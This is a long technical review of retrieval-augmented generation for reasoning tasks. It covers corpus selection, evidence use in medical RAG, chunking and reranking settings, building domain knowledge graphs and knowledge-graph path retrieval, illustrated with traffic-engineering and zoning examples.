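Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, argue that earlier tests failed because they used the wrong corpus, in many cases only Wikipedia. They built CompactDS from 380 billion words of filtered web pages, textbooks and other educational text, mathematics, research papers, code and forums, and split it into 1.9 billion passages of 256 words. A small embedding model finds a shortlist by approximate search, and a stronger one then ranks it exactly.

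With ten passages in its prompt, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 39.8% to 53.1% on MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects with ten options per question. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it rose from 46.9% to 55.9%. They also tested each source alone, with three passages and only the approximate search:

| Corpus | MMLU Pro | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 39.8 | 46.9 |
| Educational text | 47.4 | 45.9 |
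| Filtered web pages | 45.1 | 45.9 |
| Mathematics | 44.1 | 52.7 |
| Books | 44.0 | 47.3 |
| Wikipedia (2023 version) | 43.0 | 48.4 |
| Open-access papers (PeS2o) | 42.3 | 45.1 |
| Papers from the arXiv preprint server | 39.5 | 45.7 |
| All sources, same search | 47.7 | 50.3 |
| All sources, stronger search, ten passages | 53.1 | 55.9 |

Retrieving only educational text gave a score of 47.4 on MMLU Pro, almost as high as using the same search on all the sources together. Retrieving arXiv papers gave slightly lower scores than no retrieval on both MMLU Pro and MATH. Research papers usually argue for one new result and assume the reader knows the basics, which are what exam questions mostly test. On MATH, the mathematics corpus alone scored higher than the full collection, 52.7 to 50.3, perhaps because passages from other sources displaced the useful ones.

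Lyu and colleagues conclude that a diversity of sources is critical, since no single source did best on every test. That is good advice for a general assistant, but a team that serves one field has a narrower set of questions, and the table gives it a reason to collect textbooks, course notes and worked solutions before research papers. A traffic engineer predicting crashes at a site needs a worked example of the Highway Safety Manual's method. A paper that estimates one crash modification factor supplies a number for that calculation but usually doesn't explain the method. The corpus needs both, though a field's papers are often easier to download than its textbooks.

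Lyu and colleagues found a similar result with web PDFs. When they replaced CompactDS with Google Search, PDFs alone raised the small model's GPQA score from 29.9 to 34.6, while PDFs and web pages together raised it only to 31.9. They give lecture notes and solutions to problem sets as examples of what these PDFs contain.

A corpus that includes exam material may also contain the test questions. In the Google test, Lyu and colleagues deleted every retrieved paragraph that shared 13 consecutive words with the question. This lowered the MMLU Pro score from 46.4 to 42.8, which removed more than half of the gain over no retrieval. Their looser rule for CompactDS removed only paragraphs with heavy overlap, so some near-copies may have remained. Teams testing their own systems should first search the corpus for the test questions.

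The benefit shrinks with stronger models, as the break-even rule predicts. Llama 3.3 70B still gained 7.6 points on MMLU Pro and 4.7 on MATH but lost 2 to 5 points in each of GPQA's three sciences. With newer models, Arabzadeh and colleagues found no consistent benefit from CompactDS. GPT-5 gained 1.6 points on AIME and 3.5 on a coding benchmark but lost 1.0 on GPQA. The open model GPT-OSS-120B gained 1.7 on AIME but lost 3.0 on GPQA. Arabzadeh and colleagues searched with only the weaker embedding model, so a better search might have raised these scores.

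### Worked solutions as a corpus

Arabzadeh and colleagues did much better with a far smaller corpus, made of *thinking traces*, the long step-by-step attempts that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Gemini 2 Thinking produced traces for about 59,000 problems, mostly in mathematics, and the system retrieved three 512-token pieces of these traces for each new question. None of the problems came from the tests, and the team removed any that closely resembled a test question.

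Retrieving reasoning steps raised GPT-5's score on 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026 from 86.7% to 91.7%, GPT-OSS-120B's from 78.3% to 85.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 53.3% to 80.0%. With general corpora, including a live web search, Gemini scored at most 60.0%. Retrieving only the final outputs for the same problems lowered GPT-5's score to 81.7%, which suggests that the steps helped it more than the finished solutions did.

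Gemini probably learned less from the traces than its gain suggests. In the example Arabzadeh and colleagues print, all eight attempts without retrieval broke off mid-sentence. The test limited answers to 16,000 tokens, so the traces may have helped partly by letting the model finish sooner. GPT-5's improvement was about three problems out of 60. On GPQA, where fewer of the stored problems resemble the test, the same traces raised GPT-5's score by only one point.

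Rewriting the traces into short procedures, key ideas or lists of likely mistakes often helped further. Procedures raised GPT-5's score on GPQA from 83.8% to 87.4%. A cheap model did the rewriting, and all three versions of the corpus cost about $65. Specialists in a small field could use the same method by having a strong model solve practice problems and an expert check the solutions before they enter the corpus. The checking matters more there than in competition mathematics, where each problem has a known answer. Arabzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the method works in fields whose problems have little in common with mathematics.

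### From search to answer in medicine

A single accuracy figure doesn't show where retrieval goes wrong. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) followed the evidence from the search to the answer. For 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam, they listed the 1,924 facts that adequate answers must contain. Eighteen medical students, residents and fellows made 80,482 judgements about the retrieved passages and the answers. The team first published the study in November 2025 and later extended it to GPT-5.4.

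The system, a common design, searched medical papers, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia with a medical embedding model and gave the top 16 passages to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B.

The search was the first weak point. Only 21.8% of the passages contained any of the required facts, and for 31% of the questions no passage did. Together, the 16 passages covered 40.7% of the required facts. Coverage was 53.6% for patients' questions and 27.8% for exam questions. Exam questions often describe symptoms without naming the disease, so the passage needed to answer one may not resemble the question.

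The models then made poor use of what the search had found. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages in its prompt, and Llama cited 27.4%. More than half of the retrieved passages each model cited were irrelevant. The cited passages covered only 30.6% of the required facts for GPT-4o and 22.1% for Llama. About a third of Llama's references matched no retrieved passage. The team checked whether a sample of these existed and couldn't confirm it for 77.2% of them.

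The answers got slightly worse. The share of GPT-4o's answers without a factual error fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, and Llama's from 39.5% to 38.5%. Whether an answer covered a required fact depended on what had happened to the evidence for it:

| Evidence for the required fact | GPT-4o without documents | GPT-4o with documents | Llama without documents | Llama with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% | 66.8% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
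| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% | 56.4% | 46.7% | 39.4% |

When the search missed a fact, Llama often left out something it had included when answering without documents. We can't prove from the table that citing a passage caused an improvement, because the groups depend on what each model did with the documents. Still, we should expect this pattern if passages draw a model's answer towards their own content. When one patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama worked them into its answer.

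Kim and colleagues then changed two parts of the system. They had the model answer each question without documents and used its reasoning, in place of the question, as the search query. They also tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 3,200 of the experts' relevance labels and used it as a filter to discard irrelevant passages. The new tests included 2,374 questions from five medical exam benchmarks:

| Model | No documents | Ordinary retrieval | Rewriting and filtering |
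|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% |

For the smallest model, the filter alone brought the score to 57.8% and query rewriting alone to 58.7%, so both contributed. For GPT-5.4, the two changes together recovered 1.6 of the 2.6 points it had lost with ordinary retrieval. On 1,278 clinical cases from JAMA and its sister journals, they recovered 4.0 of 5.0 points. GPT-5.4 still did no better than it had without documents. When the filter rejected every passage, the model answered without any, so part of the recovery may come from showing it fewer passages.

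The improved system was still far from reliable. Experts judged the relevance of the first eight passages retrieved for Llama 3.1 8B in 27 of the JAMA cases. The share of relevant passages rose from 41.7% to 53.7%, but 36.3% of the passages the model cited were irrelevant. These tests also favour strong models, because exams and published cases cover established knowledge. Kim and colleagues point out that the best reason to use retrieval is to provide recent guidelines, a hospital's own protocols and a patient's records, which such benchmarks rarely include.

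### Settings for a reasoning task

#### Sources

A team should begin with material that explains how to solve the field's problems, then add other sources one at a time and rerun its test questions after each addition. A corpus that is too narrow can also lower accuracy. When Kim and colleagues searched only Wikipedia, or only textbooks, guidelines and a medical reference library, Llama's accuracy on the JAMA cases fell. Only the combined corpus improved accuracy on every type of question.

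The form of the retrieved text matters too. Shakya and colleagues got their best results by retrieving solved problems and having a model condense the text into one sentence that named a method, gave its formula in abstract symbols and stated when it applies. For stopping sight distance, the sentence would include the formula and the requirement to account for the driver's reaction time.

#### Chunk size

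Medium-sized chunks are a sensible default. Lyu and colleagues used 256 words, and Arabzadeh and colleagues found that 512-token pieces of a trace worked better than whole traces, which gave GPT-5 no gain on AIME. A problem and its worked solution should stay in one chunk where possible, even if they exceed the usual length.

The passages a system searches can be a different size from those the language model reads. Abdallah and colleagues found that E5-Mistral, an embedding model that accepts long inputs, scored 15.8 on BRIGHT's short passages and 44.2 on whole web pages. Part of that gain comes from having far fewer candidates to search when pages are kept whole. A team could search whole sections and then pass only the best chunks within them to the language model.

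#### Number of passages

Retrieving more passages raises the chance of including the right one but also adds passages that only resemble it. With the raw attention scores used earlier, the right passage would get 40% of the attention among five on-topic passages and 15% among sixteen.

The best number of passages to retrieve varied between experiments. When Lyu and colleagues went from three passages to ten, scores rose by 4.0 points on MMLU Pro and 0.8 on MATH but fell by 3.8 on the physics questions in GPQA. Arabzadeh and colleagues found that three was a stable default for traces. Kim and colleagues tested one to 64 passages and found that ordinary retrieval brought only small gains at every setting, but with rewriting and filtering, the gains generally grew as they added passages. A team without a filter should therefore start with three to five passages, and try ten or more only once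 it can discard irrelevant ones.

The search engine's scores are a poor guide to which passages to discard. Abdallah and colleagues tested whether the top result's score could predict whether a search had found a useful passage. The best of 14 search methods reached about 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

#### Reranking and filtering

Better ranking could bring large gains. Lyu and colleagues estimated the upper limit by scoring 100 retrieved passages by how much each one raised the model's probability of giving the correct answer, then keeping the best three. With these passages, Llama 3.1 8B reached 63.1% on MMLU Pro, above the 57.8% that the 70-billion-parameter model scored without documents. A deployed system can't rank this way because it doesn't have the correct answer, but a team can run the same test on its own questions to see whether a better reranker is worth the effort.

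A practical reranker recovered little of that. When Lyu and colleagues had Llama rate how helpful each passage was, the score rose from 53.1% to 54.6% on MMLU Pro but fell from 55.9% to 53.0% on MATH. They suspect the model rated passages without first reasoning about the problem, although it did reason when it answered. A reranker for worked solutions should probably judge them by whether the method fits the problem rather than by topic.

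A filter trained on expert labels works better than a strong general model. The medical filter scored 0.62 on F1, while GPT-4o without tuning scored 0.44. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of kept passages that are relevant with the share of relevant passages that are kept. The 3,200 labels covered 200 questions with 16 passages each, and a specialist team could produce that many.

#### Query rewriting

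Adding a model's reasoning to the query can help a search find a passage that shares no words with the question. In April 2026, Abdallah and colleagues compared the original BRIGHT questions with versions that five language models had expanded. GPT-4's versions raised the average score of the 14 search methods from 18.6 to 24.7. Weak methods gained the most, with BM25, a keyword search that gives rare words more weight, rising from 14.5 to 27.0, while the best method, Diver, rose from 29.4 to 32.3.

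The effect depended on the subject. The score rose by about 15 points in biology, 14 in earth science and 11 in psychology, and by 5 to 7 in economics and on questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. It fell by 2 to 4 points on competition mathematics and LeetCode programming puzzles, whichever model had written the reasoning. Those questions already state precisely what they need, so several hundred extra words dilute them. These figures measure the search, not the final answers.

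Mixing in keyword search can improve a weak search with less computation. Averaging BM25's scores with those of BGE, a small embedding model, raised BGE from 13.7 to 17.2, but it lowered the stronger ReasonIR from 24.1 to 21.2. Abdallah and colleagues recommend the mix only for methods that score below about 20 on BRIGHT. They also say query rewriting adds no overhead for small embedding models, but they timed only the search, and a live system also has to wait for a language model to write the reasoning.

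The left-turn problem resembles the biology questions more than the puzzles. The engineer describes a symptom, and a model reasoning about it will probably mention protected phasing, which should bring the passage describing the treatment into the top results. A request to calculate a stopping distance is already precise, so the team should leave it unchanged.

Rewriting has its own risk, because the search follows the model's first guess. In one of the medical cases, a child had ehrlichiosis, a bacterial infection, but the model's reasoning favoured parvovirus B19. The search then returned passages about parvovirus and none that supported the correct diagnosis. A team can reduce this risk by searching with both the original question and the rewritten one, then using the reranker to select from the combined results.

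## Obtaining a knowledge graph for the field

A team that has collected its documents can usually build a text index from them quickly. To retrieve facts from a knowledge graph, the team first needs a graph, and there are three ways to get one.

| Route | Advantage | Main weakness | Source for the left-turn question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt a curated graph | Someone else has already built and checked it | Its relations may not fit the team's questions | A graph that links crash types to treatments, if one exists |
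| Convert a database | A program gives the same result every time, and each fact leads back to a row | It holds only what the database has a field for | The CMF Clearinghouse export |
| Extract triples from text with a language model | It works on almost any document | It misses some facts and gets others wrong | Passages A and B |

### Adopting a graph

A ready-made graph saves most of the work, but it only helps with questions that its relations cover. In 2023, Ning, Liu and others published UUKG, a graph of New York and Chicago for urban prediction tasks. The New York part has 236,287 entities and 930,240 triples but only 13 types of relation. These link areas, roads and places of interest, so they are unlikely to include rules such as the setback for a backyard cottage.

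Before looking at any graph, a team should write down the paths needed to answer its questions. The left-turn question needs a path from a crash type to a treatment, then to a study result and its value. A graph that lacks one of those relations can't answer the question, however many other triples it has.

A team can also adopt only the *schema*, the list of entity types and relations a graph allows, and fill it with local facts. *Housing Potential Common Data Model and City Digital Twin* (Katsumi, Fox and colleagues, 2026) does this for housing data in Toronto. It takes much of its zoning vocabulary from OntoZoning, a schema of zones and land uses designed for Singapore, and combines it with international standards for city data.

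### Converting a database

Converting a database requires no language model. A program turns each row into an entity and each column into a relation. Two CMF Clearinghouse rows on changing from permissive to protected phasing would become eight triples:

| Relation | Result 1 | Result 2 |
|---|---|---|
| tests | protected phasing | protected phasing |
| replaces | permissive phasing | permissive phasing |
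| covers | left-turn crashes on treated approaches | crashes of all types |
| has CMF | 0.01 | 0.94 |

Each study result is its own entity, so each factor stays linked to its crash type. With at least 8,500 factors and four links each, the graph would have at least 34,000 triples.

#### NHTSA's crash investigations

Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard-Aware Traffic Scene Graph Generation*, converted a year of NHTSA's field crash investigations, published as 39 CSV files, into a graph. They worked in four stages:

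| Stage | What it adds | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nodes | Crashes, vehicles, occupants and attributes such as weather | 16,039 nodes of 26 types |
| 2. Structural links | Links that the tables already imply, such as which vehicles were in which crash | 122,263 links of 25 types |
| 3. Causal links | Events and factors that led to each crash, with labels that separate the party at fault from the victim | 31,104 links of 3 types |
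| 4. Bridges | Connections to two outside vocabularies, one for objects in street images and one for types of collision | 27 nodes and 121 links |

The finished graph has 16,066 nodes and 153,488 links. The program first cleaned and standardised the values to prevent duplicate nodes. It then checked automatically that nodes and links agreed with each other and with the source tables, and Huang and colleagues tested selected links by hand. In the published counts, for example, the 5,935 vehicles match the 5,935 links that place a vehicle in a crash, and the 6,487 occupants have the same number of links. There are 3,322 weather links for 3,331 crashes, probably because nine records have no weather code.

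These checks can show that the graph matches the files, but not that the investigators coded each crash correctly. They also can't make the graph suit a purpose it wasn't designed for. Huang and colleagues built it to help a vision system judge hazards in street images, and kept mainly the variables that a camera could see. Its "treatment" node type refers to the medical treatment that an occupant received, so a team that merged this graph with one built from the CMF Clearinghouse would have to distinguish the two meanings.

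#### Toronto's zoning by-laws

Zoning data is harder to convert because each city publishes it differently. Katsumi and colleagues began with 71 questions that housing experts wanted a system to answer, such as what height limit applies to a parcel. They designed one schema to cover all the questions and wrote rules that map each city's files into it.

In this schema, a regulation gives an area on the map a zone type and can set limits, such as a minimum frontage (the length of the lot along the street). Toronto's zoning file has fields for frontage, number of dwelling units and density, so a program can fill in those limits. Heights come from a separate map. Vancouver's file gives only the boundaries and names of its zones, so the researchers copied sample rules by hand from the by-law. Halifax defines its zones separately in each by-law area, so the mapping also has to record which by-law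 a zone belongs to.

Cities can share one schema even though they measure frontage in different ways, because the schema allows a Toronto frontage and a Halifax frontage as subtypes of a general one. A system can then find both without treating them as the same measurement.

The Toronto graph connects the zoning map to the by-law. After loading the data, a program links each parcel to the zone and limits of any regulation whose area overlaps the parcel on the map. A homeowner's address therefore leads to a parcel, then to a zone, then to the number of dwelling units the by-law allows on a lot there. The graph doesn't include setback rules because the researchers found no dataset of them.

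Gaps like this were common. The schema could express 68 of the 71 questions, but only 19 could be fully answered from public datasets, and nine had no suitable data. The researchers filled many gaps with synthetic data, including a list of permitted uses for each zone that they approximated with ChatGPT. Of the 68 questions they turned into database queries, 46 ran as expected, 12 ran but lacked data, four had faults and six ended in system errors. Because some of the data was synthetic, the 46 successes show that those queries work, but not that Toronto publishes the data needed to answer them.

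Katsumi and colleagues stored each source in its own section of the graph and kept the synthetic data apart from the real data. A system that advises homeowners can therefore leave out the synthetic sections. The team can also update one file by replacing its triples without touching the rest of the graph.

### Extracting triples from text

Many rules and findings exist only in prose. Older extraction programs needed large sets of hand-labelled examples for training, as *Construction and Application of Traffic Accident Knowledge Graph Based on LLM* (2025) explains. A language model can do the same work from instructions and perhaps a few examples. For passage B in the left-turn corpus, the steps would be:

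1. Schema. The team lists the entity types and relations that it wants, here the four relations in the CMF table.
2. Entity recognition. The model marks the things that the passage mentions: protected phasing, permissive phasing, left-turn crashes, treated approaches and the factor 0.01.
3. Relation extraction. The model links them. It should attach the 0.01 to a study result that also records the crash type, as in the CMF table.
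4. Merging duplicates. A program or model joins different names for the same thing, such as "left-turn-opposing" and "left turn opposite through".
5. Checking. A person or a second model compares each triple with the sentence it came from.

Merging nodes wrongly can do as much damage as failing to merge duplicates. Embeddings can suggest names that mean the same thing, but they may also place "protected left turn" close to "permissive left turn", and merging those two would confuse the treatment with the problem. It is also safer to store each number as a property of its own study result. If two treatments share a node for 0.01, the graph links them through that number even when nothing else connects them.

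#### UrbanKGent

*UrbanKGent* (Ning and Liu, 2024) extracted knowledge graphs of New York and Chicago from encyclopedia articles, web pages and Google Maps reviews. It prompted a language model separately for spatial, temporal and functional facts. Each time, the model first listed the types of entity and relation in the text and then extracted the triples.

A second task was to decide how two places relate on the map, choosing from five options, such as one place lying inside the other or the two being disconnected. The model received the coordinates and could call small programs to calculate distances. In both tasks, the model then reviewed and corrected its own output for up to three rounds. Ning and Liu used GPT-4's corrected answers to train smaller Llama models.

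Human annotators judged 200 random outputs:

| System | Correct triples, New York | Correct triples, Chicago | Correct map relations, New York | Correct map relations, Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a plain prompt | 41% | 43% | 29% | 35% |
| GPT-4 with the full procedure | 47% | 52% | 42% | 43% |
| UrbanKGent-13B, a tuned Llama 2 model | 54% | 59% | 47% | 49% |

Even the best system got more than 40% of its triples wrong. Ning and Liu filtered and merged the triples afterwards, so the finished graphs may be cleaner. The models are also old, and current ones should do much better. But the approach to map relations would be a design mistake even with a better model, because mapping software can calculate directly from accurate boundaries whether one area lies inside another, as the Toronto project did.

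Ning and Liu set no schema in advance, and their New York graph has 2,138 relation types, compared with 13 in UUKG. They present this variety as an advantage, but it can hinder retrieval, because a program that follows "has treatment" will miss the same fact recorded under "is reduced by" or "countermeasure".

#### Graphs from accident reports

In *LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Construction for Managing Road Accident Information From News Articles*, Yang and Park (2025) gave a language model a narrower task, extracting structured facts about 2022 traffic accidents from Korean news articles. They collected articles that contained the phrase "traffic accident", kept only those that described an accident in detail, and prompted the model to reason step by step. They then used embeddings to link similar accidents.

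They tested the graph with complex queries in seven scenarios and concluded that it could support accident management and analysis. These tests show that people can search the graph, but not how many of its facts match the articles. The "SimilarTo" links also need separate treatment because they were calculated, not reported by journalists. Newspapers probably favour deadly or unusual crashes, so counts from this graph could mislead an engineer about which types are common.

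Official reports avoid that last problem because they don't depend on an editor's choice. Erdenesuren and Samdantsoodol (2025), in *Large Language Models used in traffic accident data extraction from narrative report*, compared six models on about 18,000 Mongolian accident reports and found that GPT-4o and o1 were the most accurate. Sohi, Balan and colleagues, in *Towards Harmonised Rail Safety Knowledge*, extracted data from 354 railway accident reports from Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Poland, and scored their models on completeness as well as accuracy.

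A team should measure both:

accuracy = correct triples extracted / all triples extracted

completeness = correct triples extracted / all triples that the text supports

Suppose a specialist reads a sample of passages and lists 100 triples that the graph should contain. If the model extracts 90 triples and 72 of them are on the list, its accuracy is 80% and its completeness 72%. Ning and Liu measured only accuracy, because they had no list of the triples the model should have found. A model that extracts only a few obvious triples can have high accuracy while missing most of a document.

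### What extraction loses and what it costs

In their comparison of text and graph retrieval, Han and colleagues measured completeness by checking whether the answers to benchmark questions appeared in the graph. The graph contained 65.8% of the answers for HotpotQA and 65.5% for Natural Questions, a set of mostly single-fact questions.

Searching the graph lost more. The retrieved triples contained the answer for 39.2% of HotpotQA questions and 32.2% of Natural Questions, compared with 88.6% and 86.7% for text chunks. When the system also supplied the source text of each triple, the shares rose to 69.8% and 61.5%. This is another reason to keep a pointer from each triple to its chunk.

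#### Computing cost

The triple graph took 57 times as long to build as the text index. Storage hardly matters, since the graph took up 117 MB and the text index 127 MB.

On LongBench-v2, a test with long documents, building the graph for HippoRAG2 used 184.5 million language-model tokens, while text retrieval used none at that stage. Including embedding and answering, HippoRAG2 used 6.7 times as many tokens as text retrieval. Most of the extra tokens are used at the start, so they matter less to a team that will ask many questions of a stable corpus.

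Some graph methods also call a language model for every search. On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, HippoRAG2 used 1.2 million language-model tokens to build the graph and 11.3 million to search it. A team that budgets only for construction could therefore leave out most of the tokens it will use.

#### Does a better builder help?

Han and colleagues also tested whether a stronger model builds a more useful graph. They used a graph with community summaries and kept the search method the same. These are the accuracy figures on MultiHop-RAG, a benchmark of questions that mostly need several news articles:

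| Graph built by | Llama 3.1 8B answering | Llama 3.1 70B answering |
|---|---|---|
| No graph (text retrieval) | 67.02% | 65.77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.01% | 71.17% |
| GPT-4o | 68.74% | 75.08% |

The better graph builder raised the larger model's accuracy by almost four points but did not improve the smaller 8B model's, perhaps because the 8B model couldn't use the extra detail. A team that plans to run a small model should test a cheap graph before paying for an expensive one.

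The larger model's gain came from questions about comparisons and the order of events. Accuracy on order-of-events questions rose from 49.1% with the GPT-4o-mini graph to 58.5% with the GPT-4o graph. But accuracy fell from 88.7% to 81.1% on questions that the articles can't answer, where the system should say so. In a safety-critical field, the gains may not justify using a system that invents answers more often.

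The gain over text retrieval also depends on how much material each prompt contains. The graph method supplied 9,770 tokens per question, while text retrieval supplied 3,631. When Han and colleagues gave the 70B model about as much text as the graph method supplied, its accuracy rose to 71.01%, almost equal to the result with the GPT-4o-mini graph. The GPT-4o graph remained about four points ahead. Both of the models used to build the graphs date from 2024. Graphs built with newer models should leave out fewer facts, but a team can only find out how many are missing by checking a sample of its own documents.

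#### How missing links add up

Missing links do the most harm to multi-hop questions, the ones for which people usually want a graph. Suppose an answer depends on a path of three links, and each link has a probability of 0.8 of reaching the graph. If the losses are independent, so that missing one link makes it neither more nor less likely that another is missing, the probability that the whole path survives is

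0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

About half of such paths would be broken. The five-link path from the flashing yellow arrow to its treatment and factor would have a 33% chance of being intact. For 90% of three-link paths to be intact, each link would need about a 0.97 probability of being intact.

Real losses are rarely independent. If a program garbles a table, the extractor may lose every link in it at once. Losses that cluster like this leave more paths intact. If each link survives 80% of the time, a three-link path would survive 80% of the time if its links were always lost together, and 40% of the time (1 − 3 × 0.2) if no path ever lost more than one link. The true figure must lie within this range.

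Wrong links compound in the same way. If 54% of triples are correct, as in UrbanKGent's New York test, and errors are independent, a three-link path is fully correct only about 16% of the time.

Extraction misses fewer facts when documents repeat them. If two documents state the same fact and the extractor has an independent 0.8 chance of catching it in each, the link's probability of reaching the graph rises to 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and a three-link path is then complete 88% of the time. News archives repeat many facts, but a fact in a specialised field may appear only once, in one table of one report.

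### When the field has few texts

When a field has few texts, extracting a graph from them yields no new facts. Anything in the graph that isn't in the texts comes from the language model's memory or guesswork, and an engineer can't trace it to a source. Extraction can still connect facts that are far apart in a large collection. But when the whole collection fits into one prompt, a strong model can read it directly, which avoids losing a third of the answers during extraction.

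Databases and experts can add facts that no document in the corpus contains. Joining two databases can also reveal relationships that neither contains alone. *Integration of road context information into knowledge graph for intelligent analysis* describes a graph that combines accident records with information about the surrounding road. The Toronto project similarly calculated which zone each parcel lies in.

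Small additions by an expert can matter. In the left-turn example, neither passage states that a left-turn-opposing crash is a type of left-turn crash, so an extractor that keeps strictly to the text would omit that link and break the path. An engineer could add it in a minute. A team with a small corpus will probably gain more from spending an afternoon adding such links than from using a better extraction model.

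## Retrieving paths from a knowledge graph

A finished graph holds far more facts than a prompt can, so path retrieval has to pick out a few useful chains of triples. Most systems go through some version of these six steps, shown here for the left-turn question:

1. Link the question to the graph. The system matches "hitting oncoming cars" to the entity for a left-turn-opposing crash.
2. Propose relation sequences. From that crash, the sequence "is a type of, has treatment" should lead to a treatment.
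3. Find the paths that match. A program follows those relations and returns left-turn-opposing crash → left-turn crash → protected phasing, along with a path to every other treatment in the graph.
4. Rank and prune. The system keeps the best few paths.
5. Write the paths as text, usually one line per path.
6. Answer. The language model reads the question and the paths together.

Published scores usually leave out the first step, linking each question to the right entities in the graph. *PathMind* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work in assuming this has already been done. A live system has to do the linking itself. If it finds the right entity for 90% of questions, a method that scores 89.5% with perfect linking would score about 81%, or more if the model can answer some of the rest from memory.

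### Why a system can't read every path

If every entity has 20 edges, there are 400 two-step paths from a starting entity, 8,000 three-step paths and 160,000 four-step paths. At 20 tokens each, the three-step paths would fill 160,000 tokens, and almost all of those paths would be irrelevant.

Specifying a sequence of relations reduces the number of paths to search. If each entity has 20 edges, two for each of ten relations, only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths from a starting entity match a given three-relation sequence. The hard part is then choosing among the 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible sequences.

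Another option is to prune after every step. A system that keeps the best three paths looks at 20 edges in the first step and 60 in each of the next two, or 140 in total. But it can't recover a branch it has dropped. If the right branch has a 90% chance of surviving each cut, it has a 73% chance of surviving three.

Which paths a model receives can matter more than whether it receives any. Liu, Lin and colleagues compared three ways of choosing paths on WebQSP, which *GRAIL* (2025) describes as a set of real queries collected through Google Suggest, with answers from the public graph Freebase. Their tuned Llama 3.1 8B put a correct answer first for 89.5% of questions with paths chosen by their own method, 85.4% with the shortest paths and 35.6% with random ones. The same model, untuned and without a graph, scored 55.5%, so random paths were probably worse than none.

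### Planning first, as in Reasoning on Graphs

Reasoning on Graphs (RoG), from 2023, has a language model plan by writing sequences of relations before any program searches the graph. Planning with relations makes sense because, as Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable Reasoning Path*, a graph's entities change often while its relations are more stable. If an engineer adds a new treatment to the graph, the old plan "is a type of, has treatment" will reach it.

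The probability of an answer is a sum over the possible plans:

P(a | q, G) = Σ_z P(a | q, z, G) · P(z | q)

Here q is the question, G the graph, a the answer and z a relation sequence. P(z | q) is the probability that the planner proposes z. P(a | q, z, G) is the probability that the model answers a after reading the paths that match z.

Suppose the planner gives a probability of 0.7 to "is a type of, has treatment" and 0.3 to a plan that returns treatments for intersections in general. If the model answers "protected phasing" 90% of the time after the first plan and 20% of the time after the second, the total probability of that answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Systems rarely compute this sum and instead usually put the paths from several plans into one prompt, where the paths from a bad plan can distract the model.

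A planner has to learn which relations a particular graph uses. Xiao and colleagues take training questions with known answers, find the shortest paths between the question's entity and the answer, and train the model to propose the same relation sequences. The quantity that training minimises is approximately

L = −(1/|Γ*|) Σ_{z ∈ Γ*} log P(z | q)

where Γ* is the set of those shortest paths. The loss falls as the planner gives them more probability.

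This method needs many question-answer pairs for training, which a specialised team may not have. The shortest path can also reach the right answer through the wrong relation. If a training question is about where someone died, and that person was born in the same city, "place of birth" is as short a path as "place of death", and the planner learns both.

Xiao and colleagues add a second source of paths to guard against plans that sound right but don't fit the graph. A small network spreads probability over the graph forwards from the question and backwards from the answer, and training penalises disagreement between the two results. A final step ranks all the paths and discards redundant ones.

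### Searching step by step, as in Think-on-Graph

In Think-on-Graph (ToG), published in 2024, the language model itself explores the graph. It looks at the edges around the current entity, keeps the most promising ones, and repeats from there. This is a *beam search*, and the number of paths kept is the beam width.

The main cost is the number of model calls. With a width of three, each step can take three calls to choose relations, three to choose entities and one to decide whether the paths already answer the question. Three steps and a final answer would come to 22 calls. Many searches stop earlier. On WebQSP, Liu, Lin and colleagues report these averages:

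| System | Model calls | Input tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToG | 11.6 | 7,069 | 16.1 |
| RoG | 2 | 521 | 2.6 |
| PathMind | 1 | 216 | 2.2 |

Other papers report different call counts. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Free Knowledge-Graph Reasoning with LLMs via Hyperdimensional Path Retrieval*, report three to eight calls for ToG and two similar systems, and about 12 for RoG. They probably count every branch of RoG's planning as a separate call. A team comparing costs should log the calls each system makes on the team's own questions.

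In step-by-step search, the model is shown which edges exist before it chooses one, so it is less likely to plan a path that the graph doesn't contain. It can also switch to another branch if the current one doesn't lead to an answer.

#### Repeated retrieval over time

*Beyond Single Pass, Looping Through Time* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents KG-IRAG, a related system for questions about time. One model selects a starting time and place. A second reads the triples for that time and place, then either stops or selects the next ones to retrieve. In the paper's example, a visitor plans to be at the Sydney Opera House from 3:00 to 5:00, but it rains at 3:30. The system finds more rain in later records, at 5:30 and 6:00, and suggests 6:30, the earliest start with two dry hours.

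The argument for using several short searches instead of one long one is that the number of paths multiplies with each step. If each entity has 20 edges, one search that reaches six steps out covers about 64 million entities. Three searches of two steps each together cover about 1,200, provided each one starts in the right place.

The traffic questions in their test have nothing to do with safety. They come from hourly vehicle counts on Sydney roads in 2015 and 2016, and ask whether a driver can avoid congestion and, if not, when to leave instead. These are GPT-4o's scores on the 147 questions of each harder type:

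| Method | Latest earlier departure | Earliest later departure |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 36.1% | 56.5% |
| KG-RAG (up to three planned search steps) | 53.7% | 77.6% |
| KG-IRAG | 55.8% | 80.3% |
| Exactly the data needed, in one prompt | 47.6% | 72.8% |

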